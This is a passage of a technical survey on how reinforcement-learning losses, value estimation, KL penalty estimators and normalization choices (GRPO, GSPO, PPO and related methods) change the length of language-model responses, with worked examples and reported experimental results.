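LUSPO prevented the collapse in length on the vision-language model. It also produced longer responses than GSPO did in two text-only models trained on DAPO-Math-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. The table gives mean response length on validation problems and average benchmark accuracy.

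| | GSPO | LUSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 tokens, 37.3% | 3,940 tokens, 41.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 tokens, 68.0% | 11,014 tokens, 80.0% |

The accuracies cover four mathematics benchmarks for the smaller model and two for the larger one. Responses were 51% and 63% longer with LUSPO. Since the reward was the same, the optimizer caused these differences. Response length did not collapse in the text models trained with GSPO, so GSPO's loss doesn't shorten responses in every case.

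Besides undoing the bias within each group, multiplying by |y| may add length by giving more weight to prompts that get long responses. A problem with 8,000-token responses counts about eight times as much as one with 1,000-token responses, whereas under GSPO the two count about equally. Problems with long responses are often hard, and giving them more weight could lengthen responses if longer attempts at them succeed more often.

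Liu, Yin and colleagues also used DAPO-Math-17k, adding it to ViRL39K with a blank image attached to each text problem. This reversed the trend under GSPO, but LUSPO's responses were still longer than GSPO's on the mixture.

The accuracy figures cast doubt on the paper's claim that the collapse in length severely restricted the model's reasoning. With GSPO, average accuracy on six visual benchmarks was 43.6% both after training on ViRL39K, where length collapsed, and after training on the mixture, where it grew. With LUSPO, the averages were 45.6% and 45.9%. Equal weights may have helped for some reason other than the longer responses.

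### Balancing correct and incorrect responses

*Balanced Aggregation* proposes a compromise between sequence-mean and token-mean. It averages the token losses separately for correct and incorrect responses, then weights each average by the number of responses in it. In the group from the first table, each correct token would have a weight of 0.17% and each incorrect token 0.08%. Correct and incorrect responses would each get 50% of the total weight, but a 200-token correct response would still count twice as much as a 100-token one.

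The paper tested the three rules within DAPO, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO-17k (about 17,000 mathematics problems) and Polaris (about 53,000). Each run lasted 500 steps, with 16 responses per prompt. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks at the last step.

| | Sequence-mean | Token-mean | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
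| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

Balanced averaging finished first in three of the four settings, though mostly by small margins. Judging mainly by peak accuracy, the paper finds token-mean better on the 7B model and sequence-mean better on the 1.7B model. It attributes this difference to response length. The 7B model's responses varied more in length, which is a problem for sequence-mean because it gives every response equal weight. The 1.7B model had a larger length gap between correct and incorrect responses, which unbalances token-mean. This explanation is plausible, but it is hard to be sure with only two models, which also had different length limits (2,048 tokens for the 7B model and 8,192 for the 1.7B model).

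These results are for accuracy, not mean length under each rule. In the simplified setting where every response is a separate, equally likely option, balanced averaging should lengthen responses when the correct ones are longer on average and shorten them when the incorrect ones are longer. The reward pushes length in the same direction. Sequence-mean averaging can get the direction wrong. In the earlier example with two correct responses of 200 tokens and incorrect ones of 100 and 300, it raised mean length to 200.5, while balanced averaging would leave it at 200.

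The paper's other evidence against token-mean is weaker. During training of the 7B model, the token-mean loss stayed well above zero, while the other two losses stayed close to zero. The paper takes this as confirmation of a bias, but a loss above zero shows that incorrect responses are longer, not that the gradient points the wrong way. When all ratios are 1, the loss is minus the weighted sum of the advantages, so in the four-response group it would be +0.33 under token-mean and 0 under sequence-mean before the model had learned anything.

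A different baseline can remove the imbalance without changing the expected gradient. Suppose the baseline is the reward averaged over tokens instead of responses. In the same group, 300 of the 900 tokens belong to correct responses, so the baseline is 1/3. Before any division by the standard deviation, correct responses have an advantage of +2/3 and incorrect ones −1/3. These cancel when multiplied by their 300 and 600 tokens. With equal token weights, a baseline that depends only on the prompt doesn't affect the expected gradient, and one estimated from the sampled responses has only a small effect.

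The pressure on length is the same under either baseline. If the model stopped with probability 1/225 at every position, a response of n tokens would push it toward stopping by A · (1 − n/225). The sum over the four responses is +0.67 with both the ordinary baseline and the per-token one. Han and colleagues could calculate the pressure from the token counts alone because GRPO's advantages sum to zero, but this doesn't work with another baseline.

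### Token-mean does not keep responses short

Nohara and colleagues saw incorrect responses become much longer than correct ones in a sequence-mean run, but their other results show that token-mean alone isn't enough to control length. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-Math-17k for 320 steps with token-mean and no length penalty. The trained model averaged over 12,000 tokens on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and solved 19.5% of them.

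They then kept token-mean and added a reward term that penalizes length more heavily on problems the model usually solves. The most accurate of these models averaged about 6,600 tokens and solved 24.7% of problems. Only the reward had changed, so it caused the reduction in length. Clipping can't have affected either run, because every update used fresh responses from the current policy.

### Can a loss be unbiased and treat all lengths equally?

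Sequence-mean gives responses equal weight but biases the gradient, while constant normalization avoids the bias but gives responses unequal weight. *On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards* (Ding et al., 2026) addresses this conflict for outcome rewards, which give the whole response a single score. According to Schwab's *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (2026), it studies whether an unbiased gradient and neutrality toward length are compatible for different classes of policy, under explicit assumptions about what the policy can represent.

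Two definitions are enough to state a simple version of the conflict. Let w(y) be the weight of each token in response y. A loss is unbiased if its expected update is proportional to the gradient of mean reward for every reward function. It is length-invariant if every response has the same total weight, w(y) · |y|.

Suppose the policy can adjust the probabilities of at least three responses independently. Consider every reward that gives 1 to a single response and 0 to the rest. The update matches the gradient for all of these rewards only if w(y) is the same for all responses. Length-invariance requires w(y) to be proportional to 1/|y|, so both conditions can hold only if all responses have the same length.

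The assumption about the policy matters because, if only two responses are possible, probability can only move from one to the other. Positive weights then change the size of the update but not its direction, so sequence-mean satisfies both definitions. The conflict also doesn't settle whether a biased update is harmful, because an update can raise the mean reward without following the steepest direction. Schwab works out when a biased update raises the mean reward.

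### When dividing by length lowers the success rate

Schwab studies training with one response per prompt, where the baseline is the average reward over a batch of prompts. The expected update is

F = E[ (1/|y|) · (R − E[R]) · ∇ log π(y|x) ]

For a small enough step, mean reward rises if the dot product of F and the gradient of mean reward is positive, and falls if it is negative.

His counterexample has three possible responses to one prompt. The policy fails in 100 steps with probability 10%, succeeds in one step with probability 10%, and succeeds in 100 steps with probability 80%. Dividing by length gives the step in the short success 100 times the weight of each step in the other responses. The update makes the short success more likely and the long success less likely, but it also slightly raises the probability of failure. With these starting probabilities, failure becomes more likely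 once the long responses are more than about 33 times as long as the short one.

In this example, mean length falls from 90.1 steps. Without the division, the same step slightly increases mean length and lowers the failure rate, so the division reverses both changes.

Reversals like this seem to happen only when the responses have very unequal lengths. Schwab checked 1,176 sets of starting probabilities for the same three responses. None produced a reversal when the long responses were up to 10 times as long as the short one, 3 did at 20 times, and 156 did at 100 times. These proportions don't measure how often reversals happen in a language model.

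A difference in average length between successes and failures can't by itself make a small training step lower the success rate. If all successes have one weight and all failures another, a small step provably raises the success rate, unless the gradient is zero. Any drop must therefore come from variation in length among the successes or among the failures. Balanced averaging comes close to meeting the proof's condition because it gives all correct tokens in a group one weight and all incorrect tokens another. But its weights depend on the sampled lengths, so the proof doesn't carry over directly.

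An early drop in reward may also be temporary. Schwab simulated a small decision process with a nine-parameter policy and responses of 1 to 150 steps. After 512 sampled responses, the update with the division had lowered mean reward from 0.855 to 0.851, while the update without it had raised it to 0.876. After 8,192 responses, the update with the division had reached 0.971 and the other 0.955. The order was the same at half and at double the learning rate. He built the process to show the early drop, so the numbers don't carry over to language models, but the simulation shows that a biased update can eventually reach the higher reward.

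### A baseline that matches the division

Without the division, the baseline has no effect on the expected update. With it, the expected update is

∇E[R/|y|] − b · ∇E[1/|y|]

and the choice of baseline b changes the direction. Schwab shows that one choice gives the update a clear objective:

b = E[R/|y|] / E[1/|y|]

This is the mean reward with each response weighted by 1/|y|. The update then follows the gradient of b, so training raises a length-weighted success rate instead of the ordinary one. In the three-response example, the ordinary rate is 90% but the weighted rate is 99%, because the one-step success has nearly all the weight.

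A policy can raise the weighted rate without solving any problem more often, by replacing long successes with short ones or short failures with long ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues predicted the same two changes from GRPO's division by length, and with this baseline both changes follow from the objective.

Developers can also use a length-weighted baseline to reduce the variance of the gradient. Schwab notes that Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, does this in its SWE-2 model. The baseline's effect on length depends on how the loss weights tokens. If all tokens have equal weight, the baseline mainly changes the noise in the gradient, but it can change what the model learns to do if the loss divides by response length.

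## Does training on unsolved problems make responses longer?

PPO can make responses longer on problems that the model never solves, even when every response earns the same reward. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi and colleagues argue that reasoning models become verbose because much of their training data is too hard for them, and both PPO and GRPO lower the loss on wrong answers by making them longer. Their experiment is good evidence of the effect under PPO, but their explanation is weaker and can't apply unchanged to GRPO, which gets no reward signal from a problem when every sampled response is wrong.

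### Four problems the model never solved

Fatemi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with PPO on four olympiad-level problems from OlympiadBench. The model wrote eight responses to each problem per training cycle, with a limit of 20,000 tokens. A correct boxed answer earned +1, a wrong boxed answer earned −0.5, and a response with no boxed answer earned −1. The model never solved any of the four problems, and the reward stayed at −0.5. Responses still grew longer, and the loss fell as they did.

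Because the reward was constant, the optimizer must have caused the growth in length. *From Prolixity to Precision*, a post by Wand AI, the company behind the research, attributes the growth to dilution, since adding tokens reduces the average penalty per token when the final reward is negative.

### How PPO spreads the final reward over the tokens

The dilution argument depends on generalized advantage estimation. Let V(t) be the value network's prediction of the final reward after t tokens. If the only reward, r, comes at the end of a response of T tokens, each token changes the prediction by

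δₜ = V(t+1) − V(t)

except the last one, where the actual reward replaces the next prediction:

R = r − V(T−1)

A token's advantage is the sum of its own δ and all later ones, with the later ones discounted by a parameter λ between 0 and 1:

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is r − V(t), the actual reward minus the prediction. With a smaller λ, the advantage depends more on the network's later predictions and less on the actual reward. This reduces noise but lets the network's errors bias the advantage. Fatemi and colleagues used the common setting of 0.95. *VAPO* (2025), which describes ByteDance's version of PPO for reasoning models, points out that 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006, so the final reward has almost no direct effect on tokens more than 100 places from the end.

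To get the average loss, add up the advantages of all T tokens. The final error R appears once in each, with weights 1, λ, λ² and so on. For a long response these weights add up to about 1/(1−λ), which is 20 at λ = 0.95. If the other prediction changes are small enough to ignore, dividing by T and reversing the sign gives

average loss ≈ −R / (T(1−λ))

Suppose the reward is −0.5 and the network predicted −0.3, so R, the reward minus the prediction, is −0.2. The average loss is then 0.004 for a 1,000-token response and 0.002 for a 2,000-token one, because the loss is divided by the response length, T.

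At λ = 1, every token gets the full reward R, so the weights add up to the number of tokens, T, and cancel the division by T. The average loss is then about −R at any length, plus an error from the intermediate predictions that can grow with T.

Fatemi and colleagues advise against λ = 1 because they found it unstable. In a run on four OlympiadBench problems, the returns (the targets for the value network) began to grow exponentially around step 100, although the reward stayed at −0.5. By the formula, every token's return at λ = 1 should be −0.5, so something else must have affected the returns, such as a per-token KL penalty or a numerical error. Other developers have used λ = 1 successfully. Open-Reasoner-Zero used it with ordinary PPO, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*. Its responses also grew longer, so growth doesn't require the dilution that occurs in the formula when λ is below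 1.

### A falling loss doesn't show what made responses longer

Under the formula, the loss falls as T rises, whatever caused the rise. If a software fault had suppressed the end-of-sequence token, the length and loss curves would have looked much the same. The loss would also fall at a fixed length as the value network learned to predict −0.5, because R would shrink toward zero. A correlation between length and loss is therefore weak evidence that PPO lengthens responses because this reduces the loss.

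PPO also doesn't choose T to minimize this number, because the lengths of the responses are already fixed when it computes the loss. The gradient only makes the sampled tokens more or less probable, and its effect on length can differ from what the loss formula suggests. For example, at λ = 1, the average loss doesn't depend on length if the value network predicts the same value everywhere. But if that value is above −0.5, the gradient still favours longer responses, because dividing by length penalizes short failures more per token.

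### What a penalty does to the end-of-sequence token

Fatemi and colleagues also prove a theorem about the gradient in GRPO. They hold fixed every token of a response except the last, the end-of-sequence token. If the advantage is negative, lowering that token's probability reduces the loss, so the update makes the model less likely to stop at that point. A positive advantage has the opposite effect.

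This is correct for the last token, but the same update also lowers the probability of every other token in the response. Each of those reductions shifts a little probability to the alternatives, including stopping. The net effect on length depends on the relative sizes of the last token's effect and the other tokens' combined effect.

Suppose the model stops with probability 1/1,000 at every position, so responses average 1,000 tokens, and every token in a failed response gets an advantage of −1 with equal weight. In a 500-token failure, the one decision to stop pushes the model away from stopping with a strength of about 1, while the 499 decisions to continue each push it toward stopping with a strength of 1/1,000. The total is −0.5, so the model becomes less likely to stop. For a 2,000-token failure, the total is +1, so the model becomes more likely to stop. These effects cancel exactly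 when averaged over all the responses the model might write.

They no longer cancel at λ = 0.95. Suppose the value network predicts the same overly high reward at every position. The last token then gets the full penalty, and the penalty shrinks by 5% with each step back. The earlier tokens together get at most 19 times the last token's penalty, however long the response is.

| Net push on the decision to stop | 500-token failure | 2,000-token failure |
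|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| λ = 0.95 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

With λ = 0.95, training on failures of either length makes the model less likely to stop. Stopping brings the actual reward of −0.5 immediately, while the advantage of continuing depends mostly on the network's next few predictions, which are too optimistic. This is a better argument for Fatemi and colleagues' conclusion than the one based on average loss, and it doesn't require dividing by length.

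For PPO to lengthen responses on unsolved problems, the value network's predictions must be wrong. When every response earns −0.5, an accurate network predicts −0.5 everywhere, so all the advantages are zero and PPO gets no signal to change the responses. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the predictions start near zero and that a penalty for changing them too quickly keeps them above −0.5. But a penalty that ties each prediction to the previous one should only delay their approach to −0.5.

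The error might also last because the responses are long. At λ = 0.95, the final reward barely affects the value network's training targets for tokens thousands of positions earlier, so the network learns those values mainly from its own predictions. Recording these predictions during training would help test this account, since responses should lengthen more slowly as the predictions approach −0.5.

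### Value errors can also shorten responses

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) saw responses get shorter instead, also with PPO at λ = 0.95. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on a few dozen reasoning examples, then trained it on hard mathematics problems. Correct answers earned +1 and incorrect ones −1, with no KL penalty. Response length collapsed soon after training began, and accuracy fell with it.

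Yuan and colleagues traced the collapse to the value network, which they had initialized from a reward model, as is common in RLHF. A reward model learns to score finished responses, so it tends to give low scores to unfinished ones. When it serves as a value network, its predictions rise as the response becomes more complete. Each rise produces a positive δ, and these add up to large positive advantages, especially for early tokens. The researchers conclude that PPO comes to favour early tokens and therefore short responses.

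The last step also assumes that the bonus is larger for tokens that bring the response closer to looking finished, which seems likely given how the reward model learned to score. Such a bonus would shorten responses. If every token that the model might write at an early position got the same bonus, the bonus would have no expected effect, just like a baseline.

Whatever the exact mechanism, the evidence that the value network caused the collapse is strong. Before starting PPO, Yuan and colleagues kept the policy fixed and trained the value network on the policy's responses with λ = 1, and length no longer collapsed. Their full method also kept λ = 1 for the value network during PPO, while the policy used a smaller λ. In their ablations, the full method solved 41.9% of problems from the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 5.6% for ordinary PPO.

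Fatemi and colleagues say that their value network's predictions started near zero. This may explain why responses got longer in their experiment but shorter in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, although the two experiments also used different models, problems and rewards.

Setting λ = 1 for the policy as well would remove its dependence on the value network's later predictions, but it reduced accuracy on AIME when Yuan and colleagues tested it. With the value network's λ fixed at 1, accuracy was 34.3% with the policy's λ at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99, and 29.4% at 1. They attribute the drop at 1 to noisier updates.

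*VAPO* instead makes λ depend on response length:

λ = 1 − 1/(αT)

where α is a constant that the developer chooses. If α were 0.05, for example, λ would be 0.98 for a 1,000-token response and 0.998 for a 10,000-token one. Putting this λ into the loss formula makes T cancel, so the average loss no longer falls with length. But in the example with a stopping probability of 1/1,000, the push would still be about −0.98 for the 500-token failure and −0.90 for the 2,000-token one. Removing length from the loss formula therefore wouldn't remove the pressure to write longer responses while the value network remained too optimistic.

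### GRPO learns nothing from a group that always fails

GRPO has no value network to introduce errors, and its advantages are all zero when every response in a group fails, so neither λ nor the end-of-sequence theorem applies. Any KL penalty then dominates the update, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) points out. When Fatemi and colleagues trained the same 1.5B model with GRPO on four OlympiadBench problems, responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because of that penalty.

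The theorem applies when a group contains both successes and failures. But the advantages then sum to zero, so the successes raise the probability of stopping by the same total amount that the failures lower it. Any change in length must come from other differences between the successes and failures, such as their lengths.

Incorrect responses may still contribute to growth in such groups. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compares two versions of a simpler fine-tuning method that resembles GRPO. Models trained on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than models trained only on correct ones. This agrees with the Countdown experiment, in which training on the negative advantages alone reproduced the growth. But neither result concerns problems the model never solves.

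When the model solves a problem only occasionally, GRPO gives each rare success a large advantage. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* trained models on single problems and found that some of the rare successes on hard problems were shortcuts. On one geometry problem, the model wrote only the boxed number 40, with no reasoning, and earned the full reward. Reinforcing a response like that would make responses shorter, so hard problems don't always make responses longer.

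Training on hard problems can also lengthen responses to easy ones. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) tracked response length during reinforcement learning on test problems the model always solved and on problems it solved less than 60% of the time. Responses grew on both sets, though more on the hard one, and so did the use of words associated with reasoning. A problem the model always solves gives GRPO no signal, so the paper argues that the model learned these words on hard problems and then used them everywhere.

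*Shorter but not Worse* (2025) attributes the growth in response length to how developers select training problems. They usually remove both easy and unsolvable problems, which leaves those that need longer reasoning. The paper reports that keeping moderately easy problems, and giving them more weight, limited response length without an explicit length penalty. If developers usually remove unsolvable problems, those problems can't account for much of the growth in ordinary training. Problems that the model solves only sometimes are a more likely source, and on those the reward itself may favour longer responses.

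### Training on problems the model can sometimes solve

Fatemi and colleagues predict that responses will get shorter when the model succeeds at least occasionally. They trained on three sets of four AIME problems, which the starting model solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time on average. Responses got shorter as accuracy rose, with both PPO and GRPO. Wand AI also describes a set that the model solved only 6.25% of the time, on which responses got longer. That fits the prediction, but the reward was no longer constant. Longer attempts may have succeeded more often, in which case exact optimization of the reward would also have lengthened responses.

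They therefore recommend training in two phases, first on hard problems to improve reasoning and then on a few solvable problems to shorten responses. They treat existing reasoning models as having completed the first phase. For the second, they trained the 1.5B and 7B versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen with PPO on eight problems from the hardest level of MATH.

| | 1.5B: tokens | 1.5B: accuracy | 7B: tokens | 7B: accuracy |
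|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4,842 → 1,965 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 3,718 → 2,041 | 92.9% → 90.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 12,104 → 6,752 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 10,510 → 6,632 | 53.3% → 51.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 7,847 → 2,936 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 5,674 → 3,220 | 89.4% → 88.1% |
| MMLU-STEM | 2,597 → 821 | 40.6% → 53.1% | 1,093 → 701 | 50.7% → 58.1% |

Averaged over the four benchmarks, responses became 54% shorter for the smaller model and 40% shorter for the larger one. Average accuracy rose slightly for both, but only because of MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. On the three mathematics benchmarks, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points. Fatemi and colleagues chose which training checkpoints to report by looking for short responses with reasonable accuracy, so the results may somewhat overstate the method's benefits.

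Many of the original tokens were evidently unnecessary, or nearly so, but this doesn't explain why the models produced them. These two models learned to write long responses by imitating DeepSeek-R1's, not through reinforcement learning on unsolved problems. Even if unsolved problems had lengthened DeepSeek-R1's own responses, shortening the distilled models' responses afterwards wouldn't prove it.

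The cause of the shortening is also unclear. By the same reasoning as for failures, if the value network underestimates the reward for correct answers, training with λ below 1 would favor stopping sooner. But Fatemi and colleagues report that shorter responses are more often correct. If that holds among responses to the same training problem, the reward alone would make responses shorter.

In a run at λ = 1 on four MATH problems that the model could sometimes solve, responses still got shorter, but much more slowly than with λ = 0.95, where a similar reduction took roughly 40 steps. A smaller λ may therefore speed up the shortening without being its only cause. However, the λ = 0.95 run used eight problems instead of four, so the difference in speed may not be due to λ alone.

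## Does a KL penalty lengthen or shorten responses?

An exact KL penalty keeps response length near the reference model's, so it shortens responses when the reward favours long ones and lengthens them when the reward favours short ones. Training code only approximates this penalty, and some approximations change response length in ways the exact penalty would not. Two recent studies of GRPO training found that responses were longer when the penalty was weaker or absent, but neither shows why.

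### Length under the exact optimum

With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(R/β) and rescaled. When β is very large, the multiplier is nearly the same for every response, so mean length stays close to the reference model's. As β falls, mean length rises if length and reward have positive covariance under the optimal policy, and falls if the covariance is negative. The penalty does not inherently lengthen or shorten responses, but limits how far training can change the policy to increase reward.

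Weakening the penalty doesn't always keep moving the average length in the same direction, because the covariance between length and reward can change sign as the penalty weakens. Suppose the reference model gives equal probability to three responses. One has 100 tokens and a reward of 0, one has 400 tokens and a reward of 0.9, and one has 200 tokens and a reward of 1.

| β | Very large | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Near 0 |
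|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 233 | 263 | 277 | 254 | 200 |

As the penalty weakens, the short, worthless response loses probability first, which raises the mean length. Probability then shifts from the 400-token response to the slightly better 200-token one, which lowers the mean. A developer who compared only β = 0.5 with β = 0.1 would conclude that weakening the penalty shortens responses.

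Length can also change a lot with little increase in KL. If a model stops with the same probability at every position, doubling its mean length from 100 tokens to 200 adds about 0.31 to the KL for the whole response. Doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 adds about the same. At β = 0.1, that is a penalty of 0.03, while the reward for a correct answer might be 1. Real models stop mostly at natural endpoints, so the actual increase in KL may be larger, but a KL penalty does not necessarily limit length tightly.

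### Is length a proxy for KL divergence?

Park and colleagues trained DPO models with β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and sampled 256 answers from each. Smaller values of β gave longer answers on both HH and TL;DR, as expected from the exact optimum when the labels slightly favour length.

If length simply measured distance from the reference model, two policies with equally long answers should have similar KL divergences. They did not. The low-β R-DPO models that matched the answer lengths of plain DPO at β = 0.5 had significantly higher KL divergences. These policies had moved further from the reference model without writing more. (The paper gives the low values as 0.05 and 0.01. The second is probably a misprint for 0.1, since 0.01 is not among the values it lists for training.)

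Length still contributes to KL. In another comparison on HH, at β = 0.1, the length-regularized model's answers after two epochs were almost half as long as plain DPO's, and its KL divergence was less than 40% of plain DPO's. The divergence of a whole answer is a sum over tokens, so halving the length would halve it if the divergence per token stayed the same. Most of the difference may therefore come from length.

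### A penalty in the reward charges for later tokens

PPO traditionally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The two placements can affect length differently.

When the KL penalty is part of the reward, it lowers the response's score, so training discourages every choice that led to a large penalty, including the choice to keep writing. Suppose a model could stop now or write 500 more tokens, on which its log ratio to the reference model would average 0.01 per token. Continuing would add 5β to the penalty. At β = 0.05, that is 0.25, a quarter of the reward for a correct answer.

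When the KL penalty is in the loss, the code differentiates it directly. Each token's penalty adjusts the probabilities at that token's position, and penalties on later tokens don't count against the decision to continue. GRPO also leaves the penalty out of the advantage, so a large total penalty doesn't reduce how strongly a response is reinforced.

The exact gradient includes the KL penalty on later tokens, which can temporarily push response length below the reference model's. If a policy stops as often as the reference model but has changed its wording, ending responses sooner reduces the total divergence. This effect is absent at the optimum, where two responses with equal rewards have the same relative odds as under the reference model, however much their lengths differ.

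Some implementations average the penalty over each response's tokens instead of summing it. With a log ratio of 0.01 per token, a summed penalty is β for a 100-token response and 10β for a 1,000-token one, while an averaged penalty is 0.01β for both. Averaging therefore removes the larger penalty on long responses. But it also gives each token in the 1,000-token response a tenth of the penalty weight of a token in the 100-token one, which lets training move the longer response's total probability further from the reference.

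### The estimator can reverse the push on stopping

The exact KL divergence is an average over every response the policy could write, so training code estimates it from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare the two most common estimators. For each sampled token, they are

K1 = log(π/π_ref)

K3 = π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π)

The K1 and K3 estimators both average to the true KL divergence when the samples come from the current policy. Only K1 can be negative for an individual token, and K3 usually varies less.

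Suppose that at one position the reference model stops 10% of the time and the policy has drifted to 5%. If the policy stops, K1 is −0.693 and K3 is 0.307. If it continues, K1 is 0.054 and K3 is 0.001. Both average 0.017, but subtracting K1 from the reward raises the reward for stopping, which corrects the drift, while subtracting K3 lowers it, which makes the drift worse.

The table shows the expected push on the decision to stop at this position, with β = 1. Positive values make stopping more likely. These values exclude any KL penalty on later tokens.

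| | Policy stops too rarely (5%) | Policy stops too often (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | +0.035 | −0.130 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| K3 in the loss | +0.050 | −0.100 |
| K3 in the reward | −0.015 | −0.030 |

Putting K1 in the reward gives the exact gradient. Putting K3 in the loss gives a gradient with the right direction but a different strength, because it follows the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's outputs instead of the policy's. Putting K1 in the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero but still adds noise, which Shah and colleagues suggest is why it made some of their runs unstable.

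In this example, K3 in the reward always discourages stopping. If the policy's stopping probability fell further, to 1%, the push against stopping would grow to −0.066. A model that had begun to write too much could therefore keep getting wordier, even though the penalty is supposed to correct this.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with all four combinations. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried, from 0.05 to 1. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, and K1 in the reward gave more accurate models. But they report accuracy, not response length, so runaway length is only a possible reason for the collapse.

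A third estimator, K2, is half the square of the log ratio. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that K2 fixes one problem with placing the penalty in the loss, because its gradient is unbiased when the samples come from the current policy, even though its value is biased. In the table, K2 in the loss would match the first row. But this result applies to the divergence at each position, so K2 in the loss still doesn't account for how a token affects divergence at later positions.

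K1 has an expected gradient of zero when it is used in the loss, but averaging it within each response can push the policy toward longer responses. The expected gradient becomes β · ∇E[1/|y|], so lowering the loss means lowering the average of 1/|y|, which favors longer responses. This happens even when the policy is identical to the reference model and the true penalty is zero. Shah and colleagues divided their loss by the number of tokens in the whole batch, which largely avoids the problem.

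### The collapse in GRPO on unsolvable problems

In the GRPO run on four unsolvable olympiad problems, responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. The run seems to isolate the effect of the KL penalty, because the reward and the policy loss both stayed at zero. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi and colleagues suggest that responses shrank because shorter ones incur lower KL penalties.

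This explanation fits a KL penalty summed over tokens in the reward better than it fits GRPO. GRPO usually puts the penalty in the loss and averages it over the tokens in each response, so a short response doesn't get a smaller penalty just because it has fewer tokens.

The larger difficulty is that training normally starts from the reference model, where the divergence is zero and the penalty is already at its minimum. Every K3 term then has a gradient of exactly zero, so the model should not change at all. An 80-token response would also be a large departure for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which averaged about 12,000 tokens on AIME problems. If that model finished within 80 tokens only once in 10,000 attempts, a policy that always did so would have a KL divergence of at least 9.2, and the exact penalty would strongly oppose the collapse.

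Something other than the KL penalty probably moved the model first. One candidate is the Adam optimizer, which rescales gradients by their recent size, so it can turn tiny numerical errors into ordinary-sized steps. Fatemi and colleagues didn't test this or do a matching run without the penalty, and they don't state the penalty's weight or estimator.

It's also uncertain how much of the distribution collapsed. The text describes convergence to outputs of fewer than 80 tokens, but the figure caption refers only to the minimum response length. A few very short responses in each batch would be enough to lower the minimum.

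A second run makes a simple link between the KL penalty and short responses less likely. The same model was trained with GRPO on eight MATH problems until it solved them consistently, which again brought the advantages to zero and left the KL term to drive the updates. On the test benchmarks, responses got shorter during the first half of training, then length and accuracy both fluctuated during the second half. By then the policy was writing less than the reference model, so an exact KL penalty would have pulled length back up.

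### What happened when researchers weakened or removed the penalty

*Time-R1* (2025), which uses GRPO to train a model to reason about time, compared penalty weights of 0.001 and 0.0001. The lower weight led to longer responses during training, but test scores were similar. The paper suggests that the weaker penalty gave the model more freedom to try different ways of responding.

*MT-R1-Zero* (2025) compared training with a KL penalty (β = 0.01) to training without one (β = 0), and ran the experiment three times. It used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to reason before translating from English to Chinese, and scored the translations with a learned quality metric. Without the penalty, response length fell at first, then fluctuated and trended upward. The paper concludes that the penalty restricts length but not gains in quality.

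These comparisons are good evidence that the KL penalty can limit length in GRPO, but they don't show what causes the growth it limits. A weaker penalty could let the policy follow a reward that favours longer reasoning, or it could do less to offset a length bias elsewhere in the loss.

The translation results give some reason to doubt that the reward caused the growth in length. Much of the improvement in quality came before step 400, before responses grew substantially longer. Separately, a model trained to translate without explicit reasoning scored 69.62 on the quality metric for English to Chinese, against 69.43 for the model that reasoned first. If extra reasoning barely improved translations, its length probably had only a small covariance with the reward. But a small covariance can matter when no penalty opposes it, and scores averaged over a test set don't measure the covariance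 among responses to the same prompt.

The effect was less consistent with PPO. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty reduced length growth on WebGPT but not on RLCD.

None of these studies isolates how the penalty changes length. That would require holding the reward and policy loss fixed while changing the estimator, its placement or its averaging, and measuring length each time. *iGRPO* (2026), which has the model refine its own answers, tested β from 0 to 0.001 but compared lengths only between iGRPO and GRPO, not across values of β. The penalty's benefits were marginal, and the paper recommends β = 0 as a simpler choice.

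Many reasoning runs now omit the KL penalty. As Shah and colleagues note, DAPO argued for removing it to allow more exploration and save memory, and Prime-RL, an open-source training library, appears to have dropped its KL loss term. When responses grow in these runs, the penalty can't be the cause, although including one might have slowed the growth.

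## How do sampling and length limits affect response length?

A limit on response length usually pushes a model toward shorter responses, because responses cut off at the limit rarely earn a reward. The strength of this effect depends on how the training code handles truncated responses. Length can also change when the code discards some groups of responses or trains only on the responses that finish first. The mechanisms are fairly clear, but few experiments have measured how much they change length.

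### Zero reward, masking or a graded penalty

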